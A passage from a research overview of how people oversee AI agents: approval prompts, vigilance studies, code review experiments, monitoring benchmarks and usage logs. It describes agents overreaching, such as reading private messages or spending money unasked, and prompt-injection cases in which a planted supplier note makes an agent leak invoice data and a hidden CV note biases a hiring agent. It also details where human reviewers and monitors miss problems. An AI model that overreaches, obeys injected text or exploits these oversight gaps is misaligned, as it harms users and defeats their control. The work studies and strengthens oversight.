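Broad categories were part of the difficulty. "Never spend money" would have stopped both the lounge pass and the ride to the airport, so "ask" was a reasonable choice. But everything the assistant did with private information was overreach, so a "never" rule there would not have blocked anything useful. 23 of the 35 still chose "ask", though they couldn't know in advance that no useful request would come up.

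The participants didn't notice the weaker protection. People in all three groups reported feeling in control, with no reliable difference between them. The rules also didn't clearly save time. Including the time spent writing them, the average with rules was 129 seconds, compared with 142 for people who approved each action individually. The saving would presumably grow over weeks of use.

Yan at first assigned people to the three arrangements at random, but the group with rules ended up small, so Yan put all later recruits into it. Because their results might differ for reasons unrelated to the rules, Yan repeated the analysis with only the 94 people from the random phase, 16 of whom had written rules. The gap was, if anything, larger. Those with rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than people who had to approve each action, compared with 20 points less in the full sample.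 The difference between the group with rules and the group with an automated reviewer is less certain, because it was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

Some of the overreach may not have been a mistake, because the term here covers any action the user hadn't asked for. Nearly everyone approved the phone call to the airport, and they may have been glad of it. If that call is excluded, people who decided on every action blocked 68% of the overreach instead of 60%. Participants also weren't spending real money or exposing real messages.

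### Why one experiment found 14% and the other 60%

Fatigue from longer sessions can account for at most a few percentage points of the difference between the two studies. Some of Anthropic's testers answered more than 50 prompts, while Yan's participants made 18 decisions in about eleven minutes. But Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of the dangerous commands even near the beginning of their sessions.

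The frequency of bad actions probably matters more. In Yan's study, 7 of the 18 actions were bad, so participants saw one every few prompts. Anthropic's testers saw only one per session, after a run of harmless prompts. Research on rare targets predicts a much higher miss rate when bad actions are this rare, even among people who are trying to catch them.

The prompts were also worded differently. Anyone can understand "Read your private messages", but an approver who can't work out what a shell command does, or doesn't try, can judge it only by the agent's record. Recognising a destructive command also takes some understanding of the system it will run on, whereas people need no training to know whether they asked for travel insurance.

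Yan's participants also had a strong hint about what to look for. Five of the eight questions they answered beforehand described an assistant doing things the user hadn't asked for, including reading private messages and deleting old records. The instructions told them that their job was to make decisions, as if supervising a new assistant. Anthropic's testers believed they were there for a coding study, and the prompts appeared while they were working. That is closer to the position of most people who use an agent, because approving actions interrupts what they are trying to get done.

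The two experiments differ in all these ways at once, so nobody can tell from them how much each difference contributes. An experimenter could find out by varying only how many commands are dangerous, or by translating the same commands into ordinary language for half the participants. Until then, the 60% figure is best treated as applying to people who are watching for clear and frequent problems, and the 14% figure to people who are busy with something else.

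### Signing off machine advice

Professionals were signing off on software recommendations long before anyone approved commands from AI agents. The software proposes an answer and the person, often an expert, accepts or changes it, which is close to approving an action.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them. The researchers made 12 of the next 40 wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists were correct 20% of the time, moderately experienced ones 25% and very experienced ones 46%.

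Experience helped, but even the best group followed or was misled by more than half of the wrong suggestions. The main reason can't be ignorance, since these were trained people doing the central task of their profession, or the rarity of errors, since almost a third of the later suggestions were wrong.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making a decision. Combining the two tended to improve results when people were better than the AI on their own, and to worsen them when the AI was better.

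This fits the two-by-two table above. A person who can only add refusals can't reduce the number of dangers caught, though they may refuse useful work. If they can also overrule the machine, they need to know when it is wrong, and someone less accurate than the machine will often overrule it when it is right.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human overseers correct a discriminatory AI system, which is part of what the AI Act's oversight rules are meant to achieve. Its 2025 report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, describes an experiment in which 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI recommendations. They could reject any recommendation, but they were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In interviews afterwards,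 participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the researchers concluded that overseers need guidance on when to override a recommendation. Decisions made with the fairer system were less biased, which suggests that correcting the software would reduce discrimination more than relying on people to check it.

An agent can also influence decisions that have no correct answer. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (2026), Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in causal inference (the statistical study of cause and effect) to carry out a realistic data analysis with Claude Code. The specialists had to estimate how an advisory service affected farms and recommend whether to expand or close it. The analysis involved four choices on which experts could reasonably disagree, such as how to measure productivity. For each choice, a coin flip decided which side the agent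 would favour. The agent had to argue honestly, and participants didn't know about the coin flips.

Participants sided with the agent 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The coin flips on those four choices were enough to predict 82% of the final recommendations, while always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. When asked to justify their decisions, 77% of participants repeated arguments the agent had given them, and only 15% mentioned the agent.

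None of these decisions was an error, so 86% isn't a miss rate. Following a knowledgeable colleague on a close call can be sensible, and the agent's advice seems to have been good. According to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, 6% of the analyses done with the agent had serious flaws, compared with 55% of those done without it. This is a problem if the specialist's signature is supposed to be an independent check. An organisation might take agreement among fifty analysts as strong evidence, even though they had all taken advice from the same model.

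The trial was small. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Choices made in the analysis are unlikely to explain an effect this large, but the smaller results deserve more caution.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend a popular remedy, having users record their own judgement before they see the agent's, but this may not stop people from changing their minds. The specialists who had already taken a side before seeing the agent's view were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if it differed from theirs than if it matched. Writing down an opinion first would at least leave a record of the change.

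### Showing the approver more

If people approve bad actions because the prompt doesn't show what is wrong with them, a better prompt should help. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, using a problem that an ordinary prompt can't reveal.

In one example, a user asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send the auditor "summary totals only". A planted instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send it to the auditor. The recipient is approved, the tool is allowed and the file name is unremarkable. Only someone who knows how the agent made the file can see that sending it breaks the user's instruction.

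The researchers gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them malicious, and divided the volunteers among four versions of the approval screen.

| What the screen showed | Malicious requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Median time per decision |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| A short description of the action | 45% | 8% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 57% | 10% | 23 seconds |
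| Those details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 68% | 13% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 76% | 14% | 33 seconds |

On the last of these screens, the volunteer read that the attachment contained raw invoice rows and that approving the request would send them to the auditor. The screen linked this statement to the supporting log entries, but volunteers had to judge for themselves whether the action broke the user's instruction.

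Refusals of malicious requests rose by 31 percentage points and refusals of harmless requests rose by 6, so people were better at telling the two apart. Some of the improvement could come from people becoming more suspicious in general.

Most of the gain came from giving people the facts at all. The added benefit of going from the full log to the statement of the combined effect is less certain. After adjusting for differences between scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the statement cut wrongful approvals by 7.9 percentage points, with a plausible range from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The statement didn't help with violations that depended on a chain of several earlier steps, where volunteers approved 7 of 30 with either screen.

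Decisions with the better screens also took about twice as long as with the short description, and volunteers rated the work as considerably more demanding. At 33 seconds per decision, the user who had to approve 200 file deletions would need almost two hours. Spending that long on each decision is practical for a few consequential actions a day, but probably not for every command a coding agent runs.

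Half of the requests in this experiment were malicious, and each person made only 12 decisions. The researchers expect habit to become the main danger when violations are rare. If only one request in several hundred had been malicious, the volunteers might have stopped reading the statement of consequences, as Anthropic's testers seem to have stopped reading commands.

Giving people more detail doesn't always improve their decisions. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, researchers tested an interface that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final judgements were not meaningfully more accurate. An organisation that measured only speed and user satisfaction would have considered the interface a success.

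Hossain and colleagues also let the software behind their screen block actions without asking anyone. It records which data went into which file and compares the pending action with the user's instruction. In separate tests with two small language models as agents, it cut the number of runs with a harmful effect from 52 to 6 for one model and from 58 to 7 for the other, out of 120 malicious runs each. Completed runs of harmless tasks fell slightly, from 104 to 100 and from 110 to 106. The researchers suggest leaving clear cases to the software and sending people the ones where evidence is missing. When part of the evidence was hidden, blocking every uncertain case reduced the completion of harmless tasks to about 77%, so the people reviewing such cases would have a substantial workload.

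### Interrupting people, and agreeing a plan first

A different approach is to warn people that something may be wrong. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 participants completed realistic tasks with agents that an attacker had secretly compromised. In one task, a note hidden in a CV made the agent favour a particular job applicant. Participants didn't approve each step, but they had a chance to notice the deception before relying on the result.

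When participants saw only a fixed notice at the start, 8.6% perceived a risk. A reminder that stayed on the screen raised this to 20%, and an alert that interrupted the task raised it to 25%.

The alerts worked best when checking was easy. For an agent that handled cover letters, where people could spot a problem by glancing at the letter, the rate rose from 6% with the fixed notice to 40% with the alert. For an agent that managed email, it rose only from 9% to 15%. An alert gets people's attention, but they still have to work out what is wrong, and many who sensed a problem couldn't say what it was.

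Participants who missed the attack often trusted the agent more after seeing reminders or alerts, because they took these warnings as a sign that the system was protecting them. An organisation that adds warnings to every session could therefore make its less observant users more confident without making them safer.

Li and colleagues also propose training people with simulated attacks. Over 90% of the participants who noticed an attack under the two stronger warnings said they would be more careful in future. These people had already noticed an attack and were only stating an intention, so their answers are weak evidence of how the training would affect the other participants. A better test would be to bring participants back a month later and plant another attack.

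The user can also settle more of the task before the agent starts. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people supervise agents on live websites under four arrangements. The arrangements built around a plan reduced how often the agent did something problematic, but did not bring an equally strong improvement in people's ability to step in once a problem had appeared on the screen.

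A plan can lower the number of dangerous actions that reach the user even if the user's catch rate stays the same. If an agent proposes 10 dangerous actions and the user stops 14% of them, between 8 and 9 get through. Halving the number proposed would prevent about as much harm as raising the catch rate from 14% to 57%. When Hossain and colleagues tested different screens, the catch rate with a short description, the usual kind of prompt, was well below 57% even when half the requests were malicious.

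## Experiments on watching a system and checking its finished work

Someone monitoring a system isn't asked to decide on each action, so they have to notice problems themselves, either while the system is acting or later in the record of what it did. The share of dangerous actions they detect, d in the earlier inequality, limits how much harm monitoring can prevent. Psychologists have measured versions of this share since the 1940s, and in 2026 researchers measured it among programmers checking an AI agent's code.

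### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British radar operators flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, watching for blips that signalled a German submarine. They were well trained and had good reason to pay attention, but they missed more and more blips the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why.

*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes Mackworth's laboratory version of the radar screen. Observers watched for two hours as a clock hand moved round in regular steps, and they had to report its occasional double jumps.

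Accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then declined more slowly, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a US National Research Council chapter on this research. Later studies with many other tasks found that this decline, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement, is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and that at least half of it happens in the first 15. These are group averages, and Hemmerich and colleagues point out that an individual's accuracy rarely declines so smoothly.

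People also miss many targets when they are fresh. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, plots results from three laboratories that each showed observers about 30 targets an hour. The observers detected roughly 67% to 85% of the targets at the start and about 50% to 75% by the end. An employer who limited each watch to a few minutes could therefore still expect misses.

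Mackworth found that a half-hour break, a telephone call in the middle of the watch, or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. In a 1958 experiment by Jenkins, a 30-second interruption every five minutes made the decline much smaller.

People also detect fewer targets when harmless events arrive faster, even if the proportion of targets stays the same. They do worse when events come at irregular intervals, and they miss brief signals more often than ones that stay visible for a few seconds. Someone watching an agent's log scroll past can face all three problems. The experiments mostly used lights, tones and simple shapes, though, so they can't predict how many harmful commands a person would miss.

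They also leave it unclear what happens when one person watches several agents. In one well-known experiment, observers who monitored three displays at once got worse from the first target on. In other experiments, observers monitored between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, although they still missed some signals.

### Why people detect less over time

The three possible causes are a stricter criterion for reporting targets, lapses of attention, and a loss of sensitivity, in which watchers become worse at telling targets from harmless events. The first two have also been proposed as reasons people miss rare targets.

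Researchers have disagreed about the cause of this decline since 1963, when Broadbent and Gregory attributed it to a stricter criterion, while J. Mackworth and Taylor found a loss of sensitivity. The two studies used tasks that differed in several ways, including how often people had to respond.

Part of the difficulty is that false alarms can be too rare for an experiment to show a change in their rate. Suppose a watcher wrongly flags one harmless event in 1,000 at the start of a shift and one in 5,000 at the end. An experiment with 500 harmless events in each half will probably record zero or one false alarm in each. The researcher then sees detections fall while false alarms stay level, which looks like a loss of sensitivity, although the watcher has only become more reluctant to report.

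Thomson and colleagues made this argument in 2016 and tested it with a task in which people had to respond to words for four-legged animals. For one group, the researchers replaced some of the other words with names of animals that don't have four legs, which produced more false alarms. When they analysed only the responses to the targets and these similar words, people's criterion for responding became stricter over time, but their sensitivity did not fall. Critics replied that Thomson and colleagues had ignored much of the earlier literature, and *The vigilance decrement* partly agrees with the critics.

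The more recent evidence favours a stricter criterion and lapses of attention over a loss of sensitivity. McCarley and Yamani found signs of all three causes in 2021, but when other researchers applied the same method to a larger dataset, lapses explained the apparent loss of sensitivity.

If lost sensitivity were the main cause after all, a clearer display would probably help more than the breaks or more frequent faults suggested for rare dangers. Whichever explanation is right, a supervisor should be careful about treating few alarms late in a shift as a good sign, because tired watchers also raise fewer alarms.

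According to one theory Hemmerich and colleagues describe, people stop attending to an important task because they unconsciously weigh the benefit of continuing against the other things they could be doing. This fits a person who is supposed to be watching an agent but has unread emails. Other proposed causes are boredom and the exhaustion of mental resources, and the evidence doesn't clearly favour any one explanation.

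Hancock goes further and argues that the decline occurs largely because laboratory experimenters impose a dull task that has no consequences. A study of people examining mammograms, where a miss can be fatal, gives this some support. Their ability to detect signs of cancer did not fall over time. But Hemmerich and colleagues cite studies of surveillance, military monitoring and automated driving in which performance did decline under realistic conditions.

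### Watching an automated car

In a partly automated car, the software steers and brakes while the driver watches the road and takes over if something goes wrong. This is live monitoring with very little time to intervene. Hemmerich and colleagues report that studies of automated driving have consistently found that drivers become worse at detecting critical events over time. *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue* adds that drivers whose vigilance has declined are prone to distraction and drowsiness, and are likely to stop monitoring and do something else.

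A car can track the driver's eyes and sound a warning when the driver looks away from the road. But drivers can look at a hazard and still fail to act. In a test-track study by Victor and colleagues (2018), some drivers hit an obstacle while looking at it. A camera that tracked only their gaze would have classified them as attentive.

A driver who sees an obstacle in an ordinary car knows that nobody else will brake, but the supervisor of an automated car also has to judge whether the software will deal with it. If the software has handled every earlier obstacle, waiting has always been the right choice, and a driver who brakes at every hazard gets little benefit from the automation. But waiting leaves less time to intervene. At 100 kilometres an hour, the car travels another 56 metres while the driver gives it two seconds to react.

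A stricter eye-tracking system can't solve this problem, because it can only make the driver look. The driver also needs a way to tell early that the software hasn't recognised the obstacle, or a firm rule about when to brake regardless.

People who check finished work can stop, read and test for as long as they like, so their misses must have causes other than this time pressure.

### Code that passes its checks

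In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. Most rated themselves intermediate programmers. The agent edited the file directly, and participants could then read the code, change it, run it with their own examples or ask the agent questions.

They had to pass automatic checks before handing in each task. According to the instructions, the checks covered only basic functionality, so passing them did not prove that the code met every requirement.

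Each person did two rounds of three tasks. In each round, the agent's first solution was correct for one task, had a visible fault for another and had a silent fault for the third. Visible faults made the checks fail, and a comment explained the problem. Silent faults passed the checks, and participants could find them only by reading the code closely, thinking through the requirements or running a suitable test.

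Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent faults for which the researchers had a result, or 39%. The rate varied enormously between tasks:

| What the code was supposed to do | The silent fault | Fixed by |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Merge overlapping class times in each room | It also merges classes that are back to back | 1 of 12 people |
| Build an attendance list for each class | It drops people who attend more than one class | 3 of 12 |
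| Report each machine's current status | It keeps the first reading instead of the latest | 4 of 12 |
| Put waiting-list requests in order | It keeps a person's first-listed request instead of the earliest | 5 of 11 |
| Merge duplicate tags | It treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different | 6 of 12 |
| Add up members' charges | It ignores refunds | 9 of 12 |

The overall figure of 39% is a poor guide to how many faults programmers miss in general, because a different set of six faults could easily have produced 20% or 60%. The variation between faults is more informative. It is obvious that a refund should reduce a bill, whereas the fault in the class times is a "less than or equal to" sign that should have been "less than".

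Beginners fixed 17% of the silent faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often delegated work to AI agents were not measurably better at checking it.

### Feeling vigilant, acting vigilant and finding the fault

Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight that people often conflate. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they have checked. Behavioural oversight is what they visibly do, such as running tests or rereading the requirements. Effective oversight is whether they find the fault and fix it.

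Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had fixed a silent fault, so a manager would have learned almost nothing by asking how sure they were before accepting the code. In 34 of the 43 cases where participants missed a silent fault, they rated their confidence that the solution met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the fault.

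Asking people to rate their own thoroughness worked somewhat better. Participants gave themselves an average of 4.1 out of 5 on the faults they fixed and 3.5 on those they missed. The ratings were useful mainly for comparing tasks done by the same person, because people who generally rated themselves higher didn't necessarily check more.

Most participants did check. In 65 of the 71 cases they did something beyond running the compulsory checks. The researchers traced what happened in each case, and their counts show where the 43 misses occurred:

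| How the participant missed the fault | Cases |
| :--- | :--- |
| Relied on the compulsory checks alone | 6 |
| Checked only in general ways, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested for a specific problem, but a different one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the fault without recognising it | 5 |
| Recognised the fault but failed to fix it | 4 |

In the billing task, for instance, a participant could rerun the supplied example, ask the agent to check its work and test a cancelled charge without finding out whether refunds worked. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the fault, because the balance should have been zero.

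The five people who produced the evidence but didn't recognise it resemble the drivers who looked at the obstacle. An activity log would record that they ran the right test. It would also record plenty of useful-looking work in the 23 cases of general checking, so an organisation that audits its reviewers by counting their tests and comments could rate them highly even though they miss most faults.

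Participants wore smart glasses that tracked their gaze and a watch that recorded heart and breathing data, but neither reliably distinguished the people who fixed a fault from those who missed it. Simple measures of time were more useful. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they dealt with the silent fault and 5.8 minutes on the others. They also spent a larger share of their time on those tasks without typing, about 62% compared with 43%, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. They must have spent some of the extra time repairing the fault, so a minimum review time wouldn't necessarily raise the catch rate.

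In earlier interviews by the same researchers, people said that certain mistakes, such as an AI citing an article that didn't exist, made them start paying attention. The experiment made it possible to test how long this lasts. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent faults (50%) that came immediately after a visible failure, and 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between.

If this result is real, a single success is enough to make people relax again. But the 9% figure comes from only 11 attempts by six people, and two more successes would have raised it to 27%. The tasks also differed in difficulty, although the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for that. Across all the silent faults, participants did about as well after a visible failure (40%) as before one (39%). Dissanayake and colleagues call the evidence suggestive.

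Learning about their own mistakes may have had a longer effect. After the first round, participants saw how their three solutions had really performed. They fixed 51% of the silent faults in the second round, up from 28% in the first. Their tests were more likely to reveal the fault and they were better at recognising it, though they didn't check more often. One participant who had failed a task despite feeling sure of it said this suggested "a trap in the questions".

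This agrees with Mackworth's finding that feedback helps, but the participants had also had more practice by then. Their average confidence hardly changed. In ordinary work, such feedback may take months to arrive, or never arrive if no customer reports the fault.

Two of every three first solutions were wrong, a far higher rate than a good coding agent would produce. Research on rare targets suggests that people would find a smaller share of the faults in normal use. On the other hand, some participants said they put in less effort because nothing important depended on the code. One relied on the compulsory checks and the examples, saying "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct".

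### Making an agent's record easier to review

If people check the wrong things, a tool might direct them to the right ones. Researchers have tested several such tools, but not all of the studies measured whether people find more faults.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants used a web-browsing agent whose interface listed its steps and showed screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the children's price and estimated it. Three of those six participants noticed, but none of the three managed to get the right answer.

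The second study compared three ways of summarising an agent's finished work. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with an explanation with citations, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each type of summary came with different tasks, so differences in task difficulty may explain some of the gap.

People who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. The flowchart probably contributed to this, because an agent can follow a sensible sequence of steps and still misread a price. But a user can immediately see when an assumption such as "the family does not live in Washington State" is false.

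In the third study, the researchers linked the list of requirements and assumptions to the full record. Participants were not meaningfully more accurate with this version, judging 77% of the answers correctly compared with 73% with the ordinary interface. However, they recognised wrong answers faster, taking about 230 seconds instead of 271.

The new version also made participants more confident in their mistakes. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 on the ordinary interface. The researchers suspect that the green ticks beside completed requirements caused this. They had based the ticks on the agent's own record, so reviewers saw a tick even when the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement. A real product that built its checklist from the agent's reports would have the same weakness.

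*AgentGUI* (2026) tested a display for long agent runs on eight people. They answered 14 or 15 questions about each of two runs, including what files the agent had produced and how it had spent its time. Half the runs appeared in the new display and half in an existing dashboard. The researchers measured how quickly and accurately people found the answers. Looking up answers is useful, but a reviewer searching for an unknown fault also has to work out what questions to ask.

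Reviewers may also struggle to stay engaged long enough to use such displays well. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a small study in which four software engineers became less engaged as a task went on and overlooked details of their assistant's output.

### AgentMonBench

Another approach is to have a model read the record first and pick out the decisions that a person should check. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgentMonBench, a benchmark that tests how well models do this. People checked the answer key, but the study didn't test whether the models' findings help a human reviewer catch more.

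The benchmark has three parts with 100 examples each:

- **SpecGAP:** The researchers delete several conditions from a task's written requirements. The model has to find behaviour in the code that the remaining text doesn't specify.
- **SilentSwap:** The requirements stay complete, but five behaviours in the code no longer match them. The existing tests still pass, as they did with the silent faults in the programming experiment.
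- **FeedbackTrace:** The model reads the record of a real coding session up to the point where the user objected to something. It has to identify the decision that the user went on to question.

FeedbackTrace is the most realistic of the three because actual users decided what mattered. This also means it leaves out every bad decision that users didn't notice, which are the ones they most need help with.

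The researchers also built software to help the monitoring model. It groups pieces of the record that belong to the same activity, links related activities in a graph and keeps a reference to the original source. In most of the tests, which used eight models, the software helped the models identify important decisions and find supporting evidence.

To measure false alarms, Sun and colleagues gave three of the models 50 examples that contained a decision worth raising with the user and 50 that did not. These are the results for real coding sessions:

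| Model | Important decisions flagged, without and with the graph | False alarms, without and with the graph |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 90% → 94% | 88% → 84% |
| Kimi K3 | 50% → 58% | 40% → 30% |
| GLM-5.3 | 46% → 54% | 36% → 16% |

GPT-5.6 Luna has a very high catch rate because it flags nearly everything, so the person would have almost as much to read as before. GLM-5.3 with the graph is much more selective, but it misses almost half of the important decisions. If only one session in 20 contained an important decision, then in every 1,000 sessions it would flag 27 of the 50 that did, along with 152 that contained nothing worth raising.

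The models' failures were rather like the programmers'. Sun and colleagues examined the cases that three models got wrong despite having the graph, and found that the model usually had the relevant evidence. This was true of every failure on the real coding sessions and of roughly 70% to 80% of those on the other two parts. Better searching would not have helped in those cases, because the model misjudged what the evidence meant or how much it mattered.

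Sun and colleagues also tested OpenAI's Codex on five research tasks, running each task once with the graph and a set of review instructions and once without them. In one task, the agent had to choose the best version of a classifier. Without the additions, it recommended a version that scored 75%, compared with 71.7% for the original. With them, it found that 8 of the 80 extra training examples came from the data used for scoring, told the user and kept the original.

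The agent raised the central problem with the user in all five reviewed runs. This is encouraging, but the researchers chose the five tasks because each contained a known problem, and a single pair of runs isn't enough to measure how reliably the review step works. In four of the tasks, the agent corrected the work or qualified its conclusion itself. In the fifth, it needed the user to decide whether accuracy or recall (the share of true cases that the classifier finds) mattered more.

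## Usage records and interviews from people who work with agents

At work, developers decide for themselves whether to approve an agent's actions, watch it or check the result, and they can switch during a task. Usage logs record these choices. In interviews and surveys, people say what they look at and when they stop looking.

### More automatic approval, more interruptions

In February 2026, Anthropic compared Claude Code users with different amounts of experience. The data came from late 2025 and early 2026, when the product still asked for approval by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions used it in over 40%.

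Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. Anthropic defined a turn as the work an agent does between receiving a user's message and stopping.

Anthropic's explanation is that new users approve each action beforehand, so they seldom need to stop the agent midway, while experienced users let it work and step in when something goes wrong. If so, as people get used to an agent, they move from approving each decision to monitoring it while it works.

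The figures also fit other explanations. Some new users may have approved everything only because they hadn't yet found the setting that turns the prompts off. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. Anthropic looked only at accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions was running about five a day and may have worked differently from the start. Because the two trends are separate averages, they don't show that the people who turned off the prompts are the ones who interrupt.

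Anthropic found a related pattern among customers who build their own agents on its models. Claude classified 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, as having some human involvement, but only 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. These figures are probably too high, because Anthropic checked Claude's classifications by hand and found that some reported human involvement where there was none. But a customer's staff may also review the work later, where Anthropic can't see it.

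People therefore seem to be less involved in the tasks with the most steps to check. Only 0.8% of the actions in the same sample appeared irreversible, so in most cases somebody could still have corrected a mistake they noticed late. But the sample contained nearly a million actions, so about 8,000 of them appeared irreversible.

### What an interruption shows

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted. That would be fine if hardly any of those turns needed stopping, but the interruption rate doesn't show whether users stop the harmful ones. If the agent does something harmful in 2 turns out of 100, a user who interrupts 9 of the 100 may have stopped both harmful turns or neither. The rate also doesn't distinguish an interruption just before the agent deletes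 a database from one a second after.

Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 user interruptions by cause. In 32%, the user wanted to supply missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users had already got enough help (7%), wanted to take the next step themselves (7%) or had changed their requirements (5%). Some of the corrections may have prevented harm, but many interruptions had nothing to do with danger.

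Developers give similar reasons for intervening. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 people who use coding agents. Of these, 65% said they intervene when the agent misunderstands the task or heads in the wrong direction, and 34% said they do so when it is about to run a risky or destructive command.

Independent logs suggest that most correction happens after the agent has stopped. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their records. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5% of turns and pushed back after about 46%, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure.

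The main reason may be speed. Half of the turns in these logs lasted about 20 seconds or less, and nine in ten ended within a minute and a half, so a user can barely start reading before the agent finishes. Much of what looks like live monitoring is therefore a quick review after the agent has acted, when the user can still fix a bad edit but can't recall an email.

An agent can also involve the user by stopping to ask a question. Anthropic found that Claude Code did this more often than users interrupted it. Baumann and colleagues found the opposite, with clarifying questions in only about 3% of turns. Different users or definitions could explain the disagreement, but a company shouldn't count on the agent to ask at the right moment.

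Frequent objections don't guarantee that users catch most faults either. Users pushed back about equally often whether they shared the writing with the agent or left nearly all of it to the agent. But Baumann and colleagues' security scan of the finished code found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines where the agent had written almost everything, compared with 0.15 where the two had shared the work. The projects may have differed in other ways, and not everything a scanner flags is a real weakness, but users still let security faults through while objecting to nearly every second turn.

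### Approving 97 prompts out of 100

Anthropic reported in March 2026, based on company logs, that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August, it put the figure at 97%. The agents may have proposed fewer bad actions by then, or users may have become less attentive.

Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many people click by reflex, though it grants that most of the requests were probably safe and routine. The approval rate alone isn't enough to tell whether people are reviewing requests carefully. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and 10 are harmful. One user reads them all and refuses the 10 harmful ones, plus 20 harmless ones because they prefer another approach. A second user refuses 30 harmless requests more or less at random and approves the rest. Both approve 97% of the requests, but the first has a catch rate of 100% and the second a catch rate of zero.

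If users approved 97% of 1,000 requests and more than 30 of those requests were harmful, they must have approved at least one harmful request. Nobody knows how many of the requests that Claude Code's users receive are actually harmful.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that OpenAI's automated reviewer approved 99.1% of the requests it received in the company's own work, an even higher share than Claude Code's users approve. In a separate test, it refused 90.3% of artificial examples of overreach. Since a reviewer can approve almost every request and still catch most overreach, evidence that people approve carelessly has to come from tests of this kind, such as the experiment in which 1,053 testers refused only 14% of dangerous commands.

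Users treat plans very differently, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code presents for approval. Anthropic sees this as closer scrutiny, which is plausible because a plan arrives when the user expects to make a decision. But the figure doesn't measure how often users catch unsafe plans, because they may also reject a safe plan when they want a different design.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to list the meaningful decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and judge who had made each one. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what would count as finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run.

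Permission prompts mostly concern execution, so they require users to judge decisions they have handed over, often about commands they would not have thought of themselves. When users review a plan, they judge the part of the work they have kept. Users also delegate more when they know more about the task. One message from a user whom the model rated as a novice led to about five actions, while one from a user rated as an expert led to about twelve.

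### Turning the prompts off

The 97% covers only the requests that reached a person. Many users let some or all of their agents' commands run without approval.

By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written a rule letting certain shell commands run automatically, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Some rules were narrow, but Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any command. Another 43% allowed every command that starts a language interpreter such as Python, which is almost as permissive because a Python program can delete files or send data anywhere.

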